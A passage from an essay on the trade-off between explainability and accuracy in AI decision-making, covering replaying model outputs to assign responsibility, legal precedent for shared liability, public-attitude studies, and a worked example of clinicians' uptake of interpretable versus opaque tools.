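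This step doesn't hold in their own model. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 sequences of answers, and nobody can know beforehand which one will occur, but afterwards there is only one to examine. An oracle machine is deterministic, so an investigator who has the program, the input and the recorded answers can run it again and get the same result. The investigator can also change one answer and see what the program does next.

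Real systems are harder to replay. Language models often choose words partly at random, and vendors update the models, so an organisation has to save the outputs and record which version it used. Replaying the program also can't show how the person would have answered a question she never received. To work out what would have happened if an early answer had been different, the investigator would have to guess at her later ones. Long exchanges therefore make some failures harder to explain, but good records reduce the difficulty.

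The claim also misidentifies the trade-off. According to the paper, as people and machines interact more, explainability and clear responsibility both decline, while the person's influence over the result increases. An organisation may therefore have to choose between giving the person more influence and keeping the decision easy to investigate, but it doesn't have to give up explainability to get clear responsibility.

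The law can also assign responsibility without tracing the cause. Chiodo and colleagues cite *Barker v Corus*, a 2006 British case about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The court held each employer liable for increasing the risk, in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one responsible employer. A legislature could likewise make a hospital and its vendor share the cost of an AI error that neither can trace. This would compensate the patient but wouldn't help engineers find the fault.

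Blame can be unfair even when the human's role is simple. The Uber driver only had to monitor the car, which should make responsibility easy to assign. Yet she alone faced criminal charges, despite the company's poor safety culture.

### What people choose when they can't have both

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues report seven studies with 2,475 participants. People generally wanted AI to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, those same conditions made them favour accuracy. This preference conflicts with the view of Babic and colleagues that a hospital allocating scarce dialysis machines should use an interpretable model even if it is less accurate.

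*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors also preferred accuracy to explainability in the two healthcare scenarios, which concerned strokes and kidney transplants. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy. They wanted explanations partly so that people could learn how to improve their prospects and staff could find and correct bias.

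These preferences don't show that the more accurate system would also lead to more accurate decisions after human review.

Clinicians may choose differently from the public. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that designers have reason to build interpretable tools if clinicians would otherwise reject them. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted AI only to flag suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. One said the AI "doesn't have to be very accurate". They also cite research suggesting that people are more likely to reject good advice from an algorithm they find opaque.

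London replies that a preference for simpler models can lead to deaths. Both sides may be right about the same hospital. Suppose 1,000 patients deteriorate in a year. An opaque tool would identify 950 of them, but clinicians consult it in only 60% of cases, so it helps 570. An interpretable tool would identify 930, and clinicians consult it in 90% of cases, so it helps 837. The hospital should buy the interpretable tool if it can't change how clinicians behave. But their preference still means that 113 fewer patients get help than if they always consulted the opaque tool.

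Hatherley and colleagues respond that clinicians may be justified in their preference, since better predictions don't necessarily improve patients' health. They don't measure how often clinicians would refuse a more accurate tool or how many patients would suffer as a result. A hospital could find out by randomly assigning wards to one tool or the other and comparing how many patients recover. It should also tell clinicians the results, because evidence that the opaque tool saves more lives might change their preference.
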